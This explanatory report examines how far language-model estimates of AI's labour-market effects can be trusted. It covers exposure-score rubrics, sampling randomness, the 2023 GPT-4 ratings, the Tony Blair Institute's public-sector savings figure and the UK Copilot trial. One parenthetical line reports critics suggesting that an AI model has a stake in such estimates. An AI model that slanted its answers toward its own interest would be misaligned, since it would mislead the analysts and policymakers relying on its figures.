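# How reliable are estimates of AI's effects that language models produce?

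## How a language model comes to supply a policy number

A language model is an AI system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and answers written prompts, sometimes with a number. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks, legislative staff and pollsters have used such models (the best known are OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude) to estimate the effects of AI itself, including how much of a job it could speed up, how many hours it would save, what the public thinks of it and what will happen next. The results appear in reports beside figures from surveys and statistical offices and look like them, but they come about quite differently. How far to trust a model's estimate depends on what question the analyst put to the model, how the answer became a figure, and whether anybody could check that figure against real-world evidence.

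### Three kinds of estimate, and what can check them

An exposure score is a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. Most analysts start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. They give the model a task and a rubric, meaning the written rules for assigning a score, and the model returns a label. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, did this for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, with a rubric adapted from one that a team led by OpenAI researchers published in 2023. A task counts as directly exposed if an AI system can at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. It counts as partly exposed if the saving would need extra software built around the AI, and otherwise as not exposed. (A further label covers tasks that hinge on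 images.) The labels become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the occupation's score is their weighted average:

score = sum over all tasks of (label × the task's share of the job)

A job with 40% of its work in directly exposed tasks, 20% in partly exposed tasks and 40% in unexposed tasks scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5. To produce a headline figure, an analyst picks a cut-off score and counts the workers in every occupation above it.

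Ground truth, the real data used to check an estimate, is hard to obtain here because "could speed up" does not describe an event that anyone can observe. The closest substitutes are surveys of workers and records of what people ask AI assistants to do. Mouchel and colleagues compare their scores with records of Claude conversations, but they treat such records as a complement because they cover one company's product and depend on who has adopted it. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the US think tank Equitable Growth, is more critical. It says the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture", and that nobody can yet know whether they are correct. This criticism undervalues the usage records, which do test part of a score, but it is fair about the rest.

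Simulated survey answers are much easier to check. The analyst instructs a model to answer a questionnaire as, say, a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, repeats this for many invented profiles and tallies the replies. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent, and the practice is also called silicon sampling. A pollster can test the tally by asking real people the same question in the same week, but this is expensive, which is why the analyst used simulation. A simulated poll on health that was presented to readers as public opinion could therefore be tested from the day it appeared.

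A forecast gives a probability or a quantity for something that has not happened yet. If the question is whether unemployment will pass 5% by March, analysts must wait months to check the answer. They can test a model sooner by asking it about past events, but only events later than the text it was trained on; otherwise it may simply reproduce an outcome from that text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) make "no training leakage" a condition for valid conclusions in *Large Language Models*, an econometric framework for such work. Analysts cannot use past events to check a ten-year figure like the 97 million jobs that US Senate staff published in 2025. The outcome will not be known until a decade after a legislator uses the figure, when the bill it was meant to inform will already have passed or died. For now, readers can check the arithmetic and the method's record on shorter questions.

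One kind of estimate can also become another. For example, someone can turn an exposure score into a forecast by multiplying it by employment and adding a date.

### From prompt to number

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Unless the analyst has connected it to a calculator or a database, the model generates the 7 in "7 out of 10" the same way as any other token.

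Suppose the task is checking invoices against purchase orders, and the model's probabilities are 50% for "directly exposed", 30% for "partly exposed" and 20% for "not exposed". The software draws one label. The data record only that label, so they don't show whether the choice was nearly a tie or a certainty. A setting called temperature, which Anthropic's documentation defines as the amount of randomness in the response, controls the draw. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. The probability of the most likely label rises to about 66% at 0.5 and falls to about 42% at 2. At 0, the software always chooses that label.

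Even then the answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer can calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of additions depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference that results can change which one ranks first. Some newer models also don't let the analyst set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026, a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

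How much this randomness matters depends on what the analyst asks for. Mouchel and colleagues found that moving the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of their pairs when the model had only the prompt. When they also supplied news reports, research abstracts and details of the occupation, the figure fell below 1.6%. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) found much less instability in *Nine Raters, One Index*, a study of British jobs. They had models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, and measured how well one run reproduced the order of another on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeat runs scored 0.962 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.891 for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because the methods differed. Mouchel and colleagues required a single label, so a small variation can change the category when two labels are nearly tied. Henseke and colleagues asked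 for a probability on every label and kept the temperature at 0.2, so small variations had only small effects. Averaging five GPT-4o runs raised the score to 0.976.

Randomness is thus easy to fix, provided somebody checks for it. Skills England, a government body, relied heavily on language models to build the UK Standard Skills Classification, which it released in 2026. Henseke and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, and that the agency had to revise its procedure.

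Wording is a harder problem, because an analyst normally writes one prompt and never sees what other wordings would have produced. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of a prompt about investors, all with the same meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, whereas swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3, which could be chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) concludes that a prompt is a measuring instrument and needs calibration. The effect looks milder for job exposure, where light edits to the prompt lowered the reliability in Henseke and colleagues' test to 0.845.

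When Henseke and colleagues raised the rubric's threshold for a meaningful time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the order of the jobs barely changed.

The model version also matters, because a brand name covers a series of systems that differ in their training. In the British study, Gemini versions matched each other's orderings no more closely (0.745) than models from different companies did (0.756), though OpenAI's versions were closer to each other (0.841). "We used Gemini" is therefore an incomplete description of a method. Companies also withdraw old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown of gpt-4-0314, an early GPT-4 version, in March 2026, and OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) used GPT-5 as one of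 its raters to test the stability of exposure scores. After that date, outside researchers cannot rerun that part of the work through OpenAI's standard service.

### Five occupations, two models

People tend to confuse four things when they call such numbers reliable, and an invented example helps separate them. Two models score five occupations with the same rubric, and Model A scores them twice. The last column comes from an imaginary study that timed workers with and without AI.

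| Occupation | Model A | Model A, second run | Model B | Timed study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Payroll clerk | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Paralegal | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Nurse | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Roofer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Occupations above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Model A gives the same estimate to within 0.01 when asked the same question again. This repeatability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because a model can make the same error every time.

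The two models agree perfectly on rank (an occupation's place in the order from most to least exposed) but differ widely on level (the size of its score), averaging 0.34 for Model A and 0.61 for Model B. If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, one occupation qualifies under Model A and four qualify under Model B. If each occupation employs 100,000 people, a research team using Model A would announce 100,000 highly exposed workers, while a team using Model B would announce 400,000. Both teams could truthfully report that a second model ranked the occupations identically.

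The nine models in the British study ranked jobs similarly but gave them very different scores. The correlation between any two rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, while the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found closer agreement on levels using a different rubric, about how easily developers could train an AI system on each task. Its main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models, and the three models' average scores were between 29.0 and 33.1 out of 100.

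The remaining question is validity, meaning whether either model's scores match reality. Model A has the right number of occupations above 0.5 but picks translators, whereas the timed study found that payroll clerks pass that mark. Both models put translators first, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Averaging their scores gives translators 0.72, which is further from the measured 0.40 than Model A's score alone. This is shared bias, an error that all the models make in the same direction. Henseke and colleagues take this possibility seriously because developers probably train their models on much of the same public discussion of what AI can do. They concede that a panel of models cannot show whether such a bias exists.

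Which of these properties an analyst needs depends on the task. A ministry can use ranks to choose which occupations to study first. To set a retraining budget, it needs the estimated level of the effect, which varies most with the choice of model.

### Why analysts use them, and where the caveats go

The most obvious reason to use a language model is its low cost. Ludwig and colleagues describe text analysis at "unprecedented scale and minimal cost", and the typical project fits that description. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate thousands of O\*NET tasks on 35 parameters, each from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 0. That is more rating than a panel of experts would agree to do. The paper calls models a "scalable and consistent alternative to human experts", but consistency at temperature 0 means that the ratings are repeatable, which doesn't show that they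 are valid.

Official data also lag. *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), from Cohere, an AI company with its own research lab, points out that AI use is spreading faster than labour statistics can record it. The British survey that asks workers in detail about their tasks runs roughly every five years. Equitable Growth is highly critical of conjecture, but still calls exposure scores a useful proxy while no detailed measurements exist of how workers use AI. A legislator who has to vote this session may well have nothing but a model's estimate to consult. That is a good reason to consult it, but doesn't justify printing it without its conditions.

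When people repeat an exposure result, they tend to drop its conditions first, partly because they are long. A full statement would be something like "under this rubric, this version of this model labelled half of the occupation's tasks as ones that an AI tool could help a worker finish in half the time". In a policy report that becomes "highly exposed", and in a headline it becomes "at risk". This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, observe that the limits researchers state in an original paper are not always repeated with its numbers. One of Yin's co-authors writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that a worker who reads that her occupation is highly exposed may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger.

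One weekend in March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a chart in which a version of Gemini had scored US occupations from 0 to 10 for exposure to AI. Jobs paying over $100,000 averaged 6.7 and those under $35,000 averaged 3.4, and many readers took this as a prediction of doom for office workers. According to *Which jobs are at risk from AI?*, a review of the method by the think tank CSEP, the rubric reserved scores of 7 and up for work that a person can do entirely from a home computer. Such work tends to pay well, so the prompt probably produced much of the difference in scores between high-paid and low-paid jobs. Karpathy soon took the chart down, though an archived copy stayed online. In a post quoted in Ma (2026), *An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis*, he explained that it was a two-hour Saturday project and that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it despite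 the accompanying documentation. He added in a follow-up, quoted in Futurism's *Layoff Vibes*, that the exposure score has "no bearing on what actually happens to these occupations".

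## The 2023 GPT-4 job exposure scores and their spread into policy

Karpathy made his chart in two hours, but most exposure figures in policy reports come from a more careful source, a dataset of scores that three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania built in 2023 and documented at length. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of American work a language model could speed up, and the journal Science published a later version in 2024. In the title, GPT stands for both the generative pre-trained transformers behind ChatGPT and general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. Economists still use the scores in 2026, and many researchers who produce new ones start from the same rubric.

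### The rubric and the three measures

Raters read a task and imagined a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then applied the test already described, whether AI could halve the time at equal quality, and chose one of four labels: E0 (no exposure), E1 (direct exposure, through a chatbot alone), E2 (exposure only with added software) or E3 (exposure only with a system that can view and create images). Tasks that needed a lot of human contact belonged in E0. The software for E2 didn't have to exist, as long as it was easy to imagine.

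"Equal quality" means whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily. They guessed that real savings would fall somewhat short of the ratings.

The rubric's worked examples show how broad E2 is, since the rating did not require evidence that the software existed. Prescribing antihistamines is E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the case notes while the doctor makes the decision. Negotiating a contract is also E2, on the reasoning that both sides could write down their positions and let a model settle the dispute, although many people would first have to accept such a tool.

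The researchers merged E3 into E2 and calculated three scores for each occupation:

alpha = share of tasks labelled E1

beta = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

gamma = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Alpha is a lower bound that counts only what a chatbot could speed up by itself. Gamma, which the 2023 paper calls zeta but the released data call gamma, is an upper bound that gives full credit for software nobody had yet built. Beta is the midpoint between them, and most later work uses it, though giving that software half credit is a convention. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe the credit for unbuilt software as "a choice that no data can settle" and recommend that analysts report their results under several weights.

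### A barber, scored by hand

O\*NET lists 21 work activities for barbers. Six of them are enough to show the method, with labels that a reasonable rater might choose under the 2023 rubric:

| Activity | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tools or equipment | E0 | Needs hands |
| Apply cleansing or conditioning agents to hair | E0 | Needs hands |
| Discuss service options with clients | E0 | Happens face to face |
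| Maintain financial or account records | E2 | Needs a link to the shop's accounts |
| Order materials, supplies or equipment | E2 | Needs a link to stock and suppliers |
| Perform administrative or clerical tasks | E1 | Mostly writing that a chatbot can draft |

Alpha is 1/6, or 0.17. Beta is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 0.33, and gamma is 3/6, or 0.50. Half of the activities have some exposure and a sixth have direct exposure, so the beta of 0.33 isn't the share of activities that AI could speed up. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks would score 0.5 on beta even if a chatbot alone couldn't halve the time for any of them.

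A beta of a third still seems high for someone who cuts hair all day. For most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice the weight of the others. If the three E0 activities are core and the rest are not, the barber's beta falls to 2/9, or 0.22. If activities are instead weighted by time, and the barber spends 90% of the day on those three and divides the rest equally among the others, beta is 0.07.

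Eloundou and colleagues themselves note that ignoring the relative importance of tasks produces some curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings does little to fix this, because the ratings run only from 1 to 5 and can't reflect that one task takes fifty times as long as another. In the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, occupation scores with and without these weights correlated at 0.9995.

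The score also depends on how O\*NET divides up the work. O\*NET has a separate entry for maintaining client records, and adding it to the table as another E2 activity raises the barber's gamma from 0.50 to 0.57, though the job hasn't changed.

### What the ratings showed, and how far GPT-4 agreed with people

GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks, covering 1,016 occupations. People labelled O\*NET's 2,087 general work activities and some of the tasks, and the researchers derived the remaining human scores from those labels. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and left most of the others to contractors who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These contractors knew the technology well, but came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly couldn't see which job an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, is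 part of the work of both casino cashiers and online merchants.

The best-known result uses beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the measure. With the human ratings, it was only 3% on alpha but up to 49% on gamma. The abstract of *GPTs are GPTs* as published in Science leads with a similar range instead. Language models alone would affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and the share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

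Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when, or whether, employers would adopt the technology. Their definition of exposure covers both helping workers and replacing them. An early Vice headline nevertheless said that 80% of US workers "will have jobs impacted by GPT", which turned a possibility into a prediction and left out the 10% threshold.

How well GPT-4 matched the human raters also depends on the measure:

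| Measure | Same label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (is the task directly exposed?) | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| Beta (which of the three labels applies?) | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| Gamma (is the task exposed at all?) | 82.1% | 0.654 |

The 80.8% agreement on alpha is not far above what chance would produce, because most tasks are not directly exposed. People applied the E1 label to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 applied it to 14%. Two raters who assigned the label at random at those rates would agree on 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86, or about 75% of tasks. The figures imply that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed, even though both labeled a similar number. Agreement on gamma is much more meaningful, since chance alone would produce only about 50%.

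Some of the remaining agreement comes from the design, because the researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt until its answers better fitted a sample of human labels. They disclosed this, and it is a sensible way to get a model to follow a rubric, but it means the human ratings are not a fully independent check. The human ratings also weren't based on timing workers, and Eloundou and colleagues write that no set of ratings should count as "the definitive ground truth" for the others.

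The researchers also warn that GPT-4's labels are sensitive to the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt, the examples and the definitions of key terms. Across 750 occupations, the average beta was 0.33 with the main GPT-4 prompt and 0.26 with a slightly different one, while the human ratings averaged 0.29. Both prompts gave similar results when they compared the scores with older measures of automation. But a drop of about a fifth in the average score is large for anyone counting the workers above a cut-off.

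### How the GPT-4 ratings became the standard

Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings as their primary results and released them along with GPT-4's. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a later scoring project, compares its own results with each set for 923 occupations, but much of the later work uses only GPT-4's ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4 beta series as its main measure and leaves the human series out of its comparisons, though it states plainly that beta is not a record of people using AI at work. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that the vast majority of headline-making studies of AI and jobs rest on this one set of scores, and describes GPT-4 as having determined them. That is correct for the series in common use, but the article doesn't mention that a human alternative exists.

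Lund and colleagues traced a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the scores, including work from universities, research organisations, AI companies and government. Some of these studies use the scores indirectly, through other studies. A February 2026 report on how AI may change career paths, from the US think tank the Brookings Institution, cites only two intermediate studies, one from Brookings and one from Anthropic. Readers would have to follow the references back twice to find the source of the exposure figures.

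The scores are tied to American occupation codes, so researchers in other countries need a crosswalk, a table that matches one country's job categories to another's. The match is rarely one to one. Suppose a British category combines two American occupations that score 0.2 and 0.6. A simple average gives 0.4, but if 90% of the British workers do the first job, the right figure is 0.24. Even with a perfect crosswalk, researchers have to assume that a British payroll clerk does the same tasks as an American one.

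Lund and colleagues describe how this affected two studies. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot adoption, and had to limit the study to occupations with a clean match. In Britain, Serôdio (2026) converted the scores and used them as one of four exposure measures in an analysis of employment, wages and hours. The Danish use is easier to defend because the scores only determined which occupations to study, and the researchers then collected evidence about what had happened.

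### What policy documents take the scores to mean

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the economic effects of policy, used the 2023 ratings to project economic growth. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimates that 42% of current jobs and 40% of GDP are potentially exposed to "automation". That word is stronger than "exposure", but it is partly justified because he used a separate scale from the same project. On that scale, raters judged how much of each task AI could complete at high quality, rather than whether it would halve the time a worker needs for the task.

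The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier used that scale and arrived at about 20% of GDP. Arnon explains the difference in an appendix. Each of them had to convert the rating bands into numbers, and they chose different ones:

| Share of the task AI could do | Acemoglu | Arnon, main estimate | Arnon, broader estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50–90% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
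| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of GDP exposed** | **about 20%** | **40%** | **48%** |

Most of the gap comes from the middle band. Acemoglu read its score of 0.5 as "AI can do half of this task" and excluded it, but in the original definition the band runs from 50% to 90%. Arnon's reading is closer to that definition. This affects his forecast because he multiplies the exposed share by the proportion of tasks worth automating (23%) and by the expected cost savings. Raising the exposed share from 40% to 48% increases the productivity gain projected for 2075 from 3.7% to 4.4%.

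Arnon is open about this arithmetic and urges caution about the projections. But the limitations he lists concern product quality, new kinds of work and innovation, not the accuracy of the ratings. Elsewhere he treats a rater's judgement from 2023 as an observed property of the jobs when he writes of "jobs that can be performed entirely by generative AI".

The earlier Brookings study, led by one of the original researchers (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), combines exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and ability to move. As Lund and colleagues summarise it, highly exposed workers tend to be better placed than others to adapt, so exposure alone is a poor guide to who will need help. The study's title goes further than this conclusion by referring to "AI-driven job displacement". The scores cannot establish displacement, because a task that AI helps a worker finish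 sooner can receive the same label as a task that AI takes away.

### A fixed date, one country and a list of tasks

The scores describe technology from early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models. The rubric gave summarising a document longer than 2,000 words and looking up current facts on the internet as examples of tasks that would need additional software. Ordinary chatbots now do both. Mouchel and colleagues updated the rubric for 2026 and defined direct exposure around a system that browses the web and works in office software through the worker's own account. Many tasks that were correctly labelled E2 in 2023 should therefore be E1 today, and some E0 labels will also be out of date.

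Lund and colleagues estimate that capability has grown by about 26% since GPT-4, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Capability has clearly grown, but the percentage means little because the index has no natural zero. It also doesn't imply that exposure has risen by 26%, and Lund and colleagues caution that economic effects lag well behind capability. Rerunning the old rubric with newer models doesn't establish how much exposure has changed either, because their scores differ widely.

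O\*NET also describes American jobs in English, and it has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who help build AI systems. Its quarterly updates have added, dropped and re-rated tasks since 2023. Even so, a study of job postings in 39 countries that Lund and colleagues cite uses the 2023 beta scores as its main measure of exposure.

The most basic assumption is that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues doubted this themselves, noting that a list may omit skills that workers use without naming them, and that some tasks depend on others. If the breakdown misrepresents how people work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues describe a model by Demirer and colleagues (2026) in which the order of tasks matters, because AI takes over unbroken chains of steps and firms then reassemble the remaining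 steps into new jobs. Two six-step jobs would receive the same exposure score if AI could do three of the steps in each. But a firm can hand over all three together only if they come one after another. If they alternate with human steps, someone has to pass the work back and forth, and much of the saving may disappear.

Most of these criticisms start from limits that Eloundou and colleagues stated in 2023. They also published their rubric and formulas, collected human ratings, tested a second prompt and reported where the raters disagreed. This openness allowed Arnon to find the source of a twofold difference between two estimates of GDP. Lund and colleagues fairly call the work "a genuine methodological contribution", and the Financial Times rightly considers it "perfectly defensible" to have a model classify thousands of tasks. Later users are mainly responsible for reading a 2023 estimate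 of possible time savings as a current count of threatened jobs. Mouchel and colleagues do identify a shortcoming in the original design, which made no provision for repeating the measurement as the technology changed.

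## The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 estimate of public-sector time savings

The 2023 exposure scores record which tasks AI could speed up, but not how many hours a worker would save, which is needed for a budget figure. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank founded by the former prime minister, used GPT-4 to estimate those hours. It published its estimate in July 2024, days after Labour, the party Blair once led, returned to power.

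The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimates that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. After some exclusions, the institute valued the saving at £41 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP. It used the same one-fifth figure in a companion report on the public finances, *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*. Blair quoted the figure on BBC radio on the day of publication (Dunton 2024, *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*).

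### From 19,281 tasks to £41 billion

The calculation combines official data, GPT-4's answers and the institute's own assumptions:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| List 19,281 work tasks from O\*NET | Data, on American jobs |
| Sort each task by features that affect whether AI can do it | GPT-4 |
| Choose an AI tool for each task, estimate the time saved and judge whether the tool is worth its cost | GPT-4 |
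| Average the savings for each occupation, weighted by time spent on each task | Calculation, with estimated weights |
| Apply the averages to British public-sector workers | Survey data, plus the assumption that British and American jobs contain the same tasks |
| Leave out 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions | Assumption |
| Multiply by the wage bill | Data, plus the assumption that the government cuts posts as hours fall |
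| Subtract the cost of technology, training and redundancy | Mostly assumption |

The institute had considered using experts for the second and third steps, but decided that asking them to judge so many tasks would make the analysis "intractable". The computer scientist Dallas Card quotes this passage in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*.

GPT-4 answered in stages. It first categorised each task, and the institute used the category to write a second prompt that included an assumption about whether AI could probably do the task. GPT-4 then named a type of tool, from free chatbots to advanced robots, and estimated the time saved. Working in stages can make the answers more consistent, but the second stage doesn't check the first. If GPT-4 miscategorises a home visit as paperwork, the second prompt will include the assumption that AI can probably do it.

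The total share of working time saved is the sum of GPT-4's estimated savings for each task, weighted by the share of time spent on that task. Suppose a council officer spends 30% of her week drafting letters, 20% checking records and 50% meeting residents. If GPT-4 estimates savings of 50%, 25% and nothing, the total is 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.5 × 0%, or 20% of her week. O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so the weights are uncertain too.

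The institute described these steps more fully four months later in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), which applied the same method to private companies. The paper explains that the institute ignored savings from expensive equipment in any occupation where they came to less than 10% of working time, and that it matched the American occupations to workers in the UK's Labour Force Survey.

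The institute estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks. If those tasks take up about 40% of working time, AI would have to halve the time they take, on average, to save a fifth of all working time. That is a large average saving to expect across all public services.

The Tony Blair Institute then converted the time savings into money. The public sector employs nearly 6 million people at a cost of £240 billion a year. The Institute assumed that doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers would use any time saved to work less unpaid overtime, so it didn't count their savings as cuts to the wage bill. This lowered the total saving from a fifth to about a sixth, and a sixth of £240 billion is roughly the published £41 billion. If all staff had similar hours and pay, the other 3.7 million would have to save about 27% of their time to produce that saving.

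Running costs of £4 billion a year reduce the gain to £37 billion. The institute reports a long-run benefit of £9 for every £1 spent, but only £1.80 after five years, and even that requires a fast rollout. It also acknowledges that the government could spend the savings on more frontline staff instead of cutting about a million posts.

Each percentage point of the wage bill is worth £2.4 billion a year. If GPT-4's estimates of the time savings are twice what workers would achieve, the gross figure falls to about £20 billion, and accurate cost estimates would not correct that error.

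### The critics and the institute's reply

The technology news site 404 Media drew attention to GPT-4's role in the estimate. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the site that the researchers "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball". She added that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could not make its output a sound empirical basis. PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) reports her remarks and notes that several news outlets had covered the findings without mentioning ChatGPT.

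The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". Its spokesperson said the researchers had "trained a version of ChatGPT by prompting it with a rubric", refined the rubric on about 200 tasks, and compared the output with expert assessments and published studies before applying the rubric to the full list. The spokesperson also noted that Blair had told the launch conference that such figures have "no definitive precision".

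The reply is right that this was more than a single question to a chatbot. But "trained" is misleading, because improving a prompt doesn't change a model's internal parameters, as training does. The November report uses "fine-tune", which normally means extra training, but then describes a rubric of prompts.

The test on 200 tasks is also weaker than it sounds. It covered only about 1% of the list, and the researchers refined the prompt on the same tasks they used to check it, as with the 2023 scores. An independent check would have required experts to score a new set of tasks after the institute had stopped changing the prompt. The spokesperson did not say how often GPT-4 and the experts agreed.

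The institute also compared its estimated time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists with a published study of related tasks, and found them "very close". But the institute's estimates cover whole jobs, while the study covers only some tasks. When AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill half the week and doesn't speed up the rest of the job, the worker saves 12.5% overall. A match for two office occupations is also weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for work in a prison or a hospital ward.

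The Tony Blair Institute justified using a model in part by saying that earlier studies had used ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd", because its training text reflects the knowledge of many people. Crowds are often accurate when their members make independent mistakes that cancel out. If a model is trained on thousands of articles that repeat one optimistic claim, the mistakes are not independent and do not cancel out. Card adds that learning which words tend to follow others is a different task from drawing statistical inferences from the facts behind them.

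Card also argues that much of the mockery would have disappeared if experts had produced the same numbers, and that experts might not deserve the extra trust. For example, one O\*NET task involves compiling data on drainage and the location of structures for landscaping plans. Some software already helps with this, and better software would change the task, so it is unclear what a person should imagine when estimating the time saved. Human raters would also have had to work from American task lists, and their answers would also have depended on the assumption that saved hours become budget cuts.

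Other objections vary in how much they depend on the model. Consultancy.uk's *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* (2024) argues that GPT-4 must have made mistakes somewhere in nearly 20,000 answers. It surely did, but so would people, and scattered mistakes matter much less to the total than a consistent tendency to overestimate. The same article repeats a complaint about the institute's largest donor, Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle could profit from public spending on data centres. That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, whoever rated the tasks. (Critics also objected that an AI model has a stake in the answer.)

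Some objections do apply specifically to the model. GPT-4 returned one estimate per task, which made the result look more settled than it was, whereas a panel of experts would have given readers a range. Card also found too little published detail to replicate the work. Experts' ratings can be just as hard to reproduce, but the institute could easily have released the prompts and all 19,281 of the model's answers.

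The critics sometimes misstated the claim as well. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) said the idea that AI could do 40% of public-sector work came from ChatGPT, but the institute had written that AI could *partly* automate 40% of tasks.

The institute continued to use the scores. According to UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government*, the institute later matched one council's work to its database of 19,000 tasks. It estimated that AI could automate or improve at least 26% of the council's tasks and save a million hours a year, worth £30 million. It then estimated that the potential gains for councils across England and Wales were worth up to £8 billion a year.

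### What the Copilot trials recorded

From October to December 2024, the government trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, with 20,000 officials in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

Those minutes were self-reported rather than timed. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

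The survey reached an unusually keen group. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If inactive users saved nothing and active users saved as much as the respondents, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about 21.

These conditions soon received little attention. The UK government announced that Copilot saved users nearly two weeks a year. A minister described the methodology as "robust" in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025). Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* equates the saving to giving 1,130 people a full year back, which is true only if all 20,000 licence holders saved 26 minutes a day. A note at the end does disclose that the savings were self-reported.

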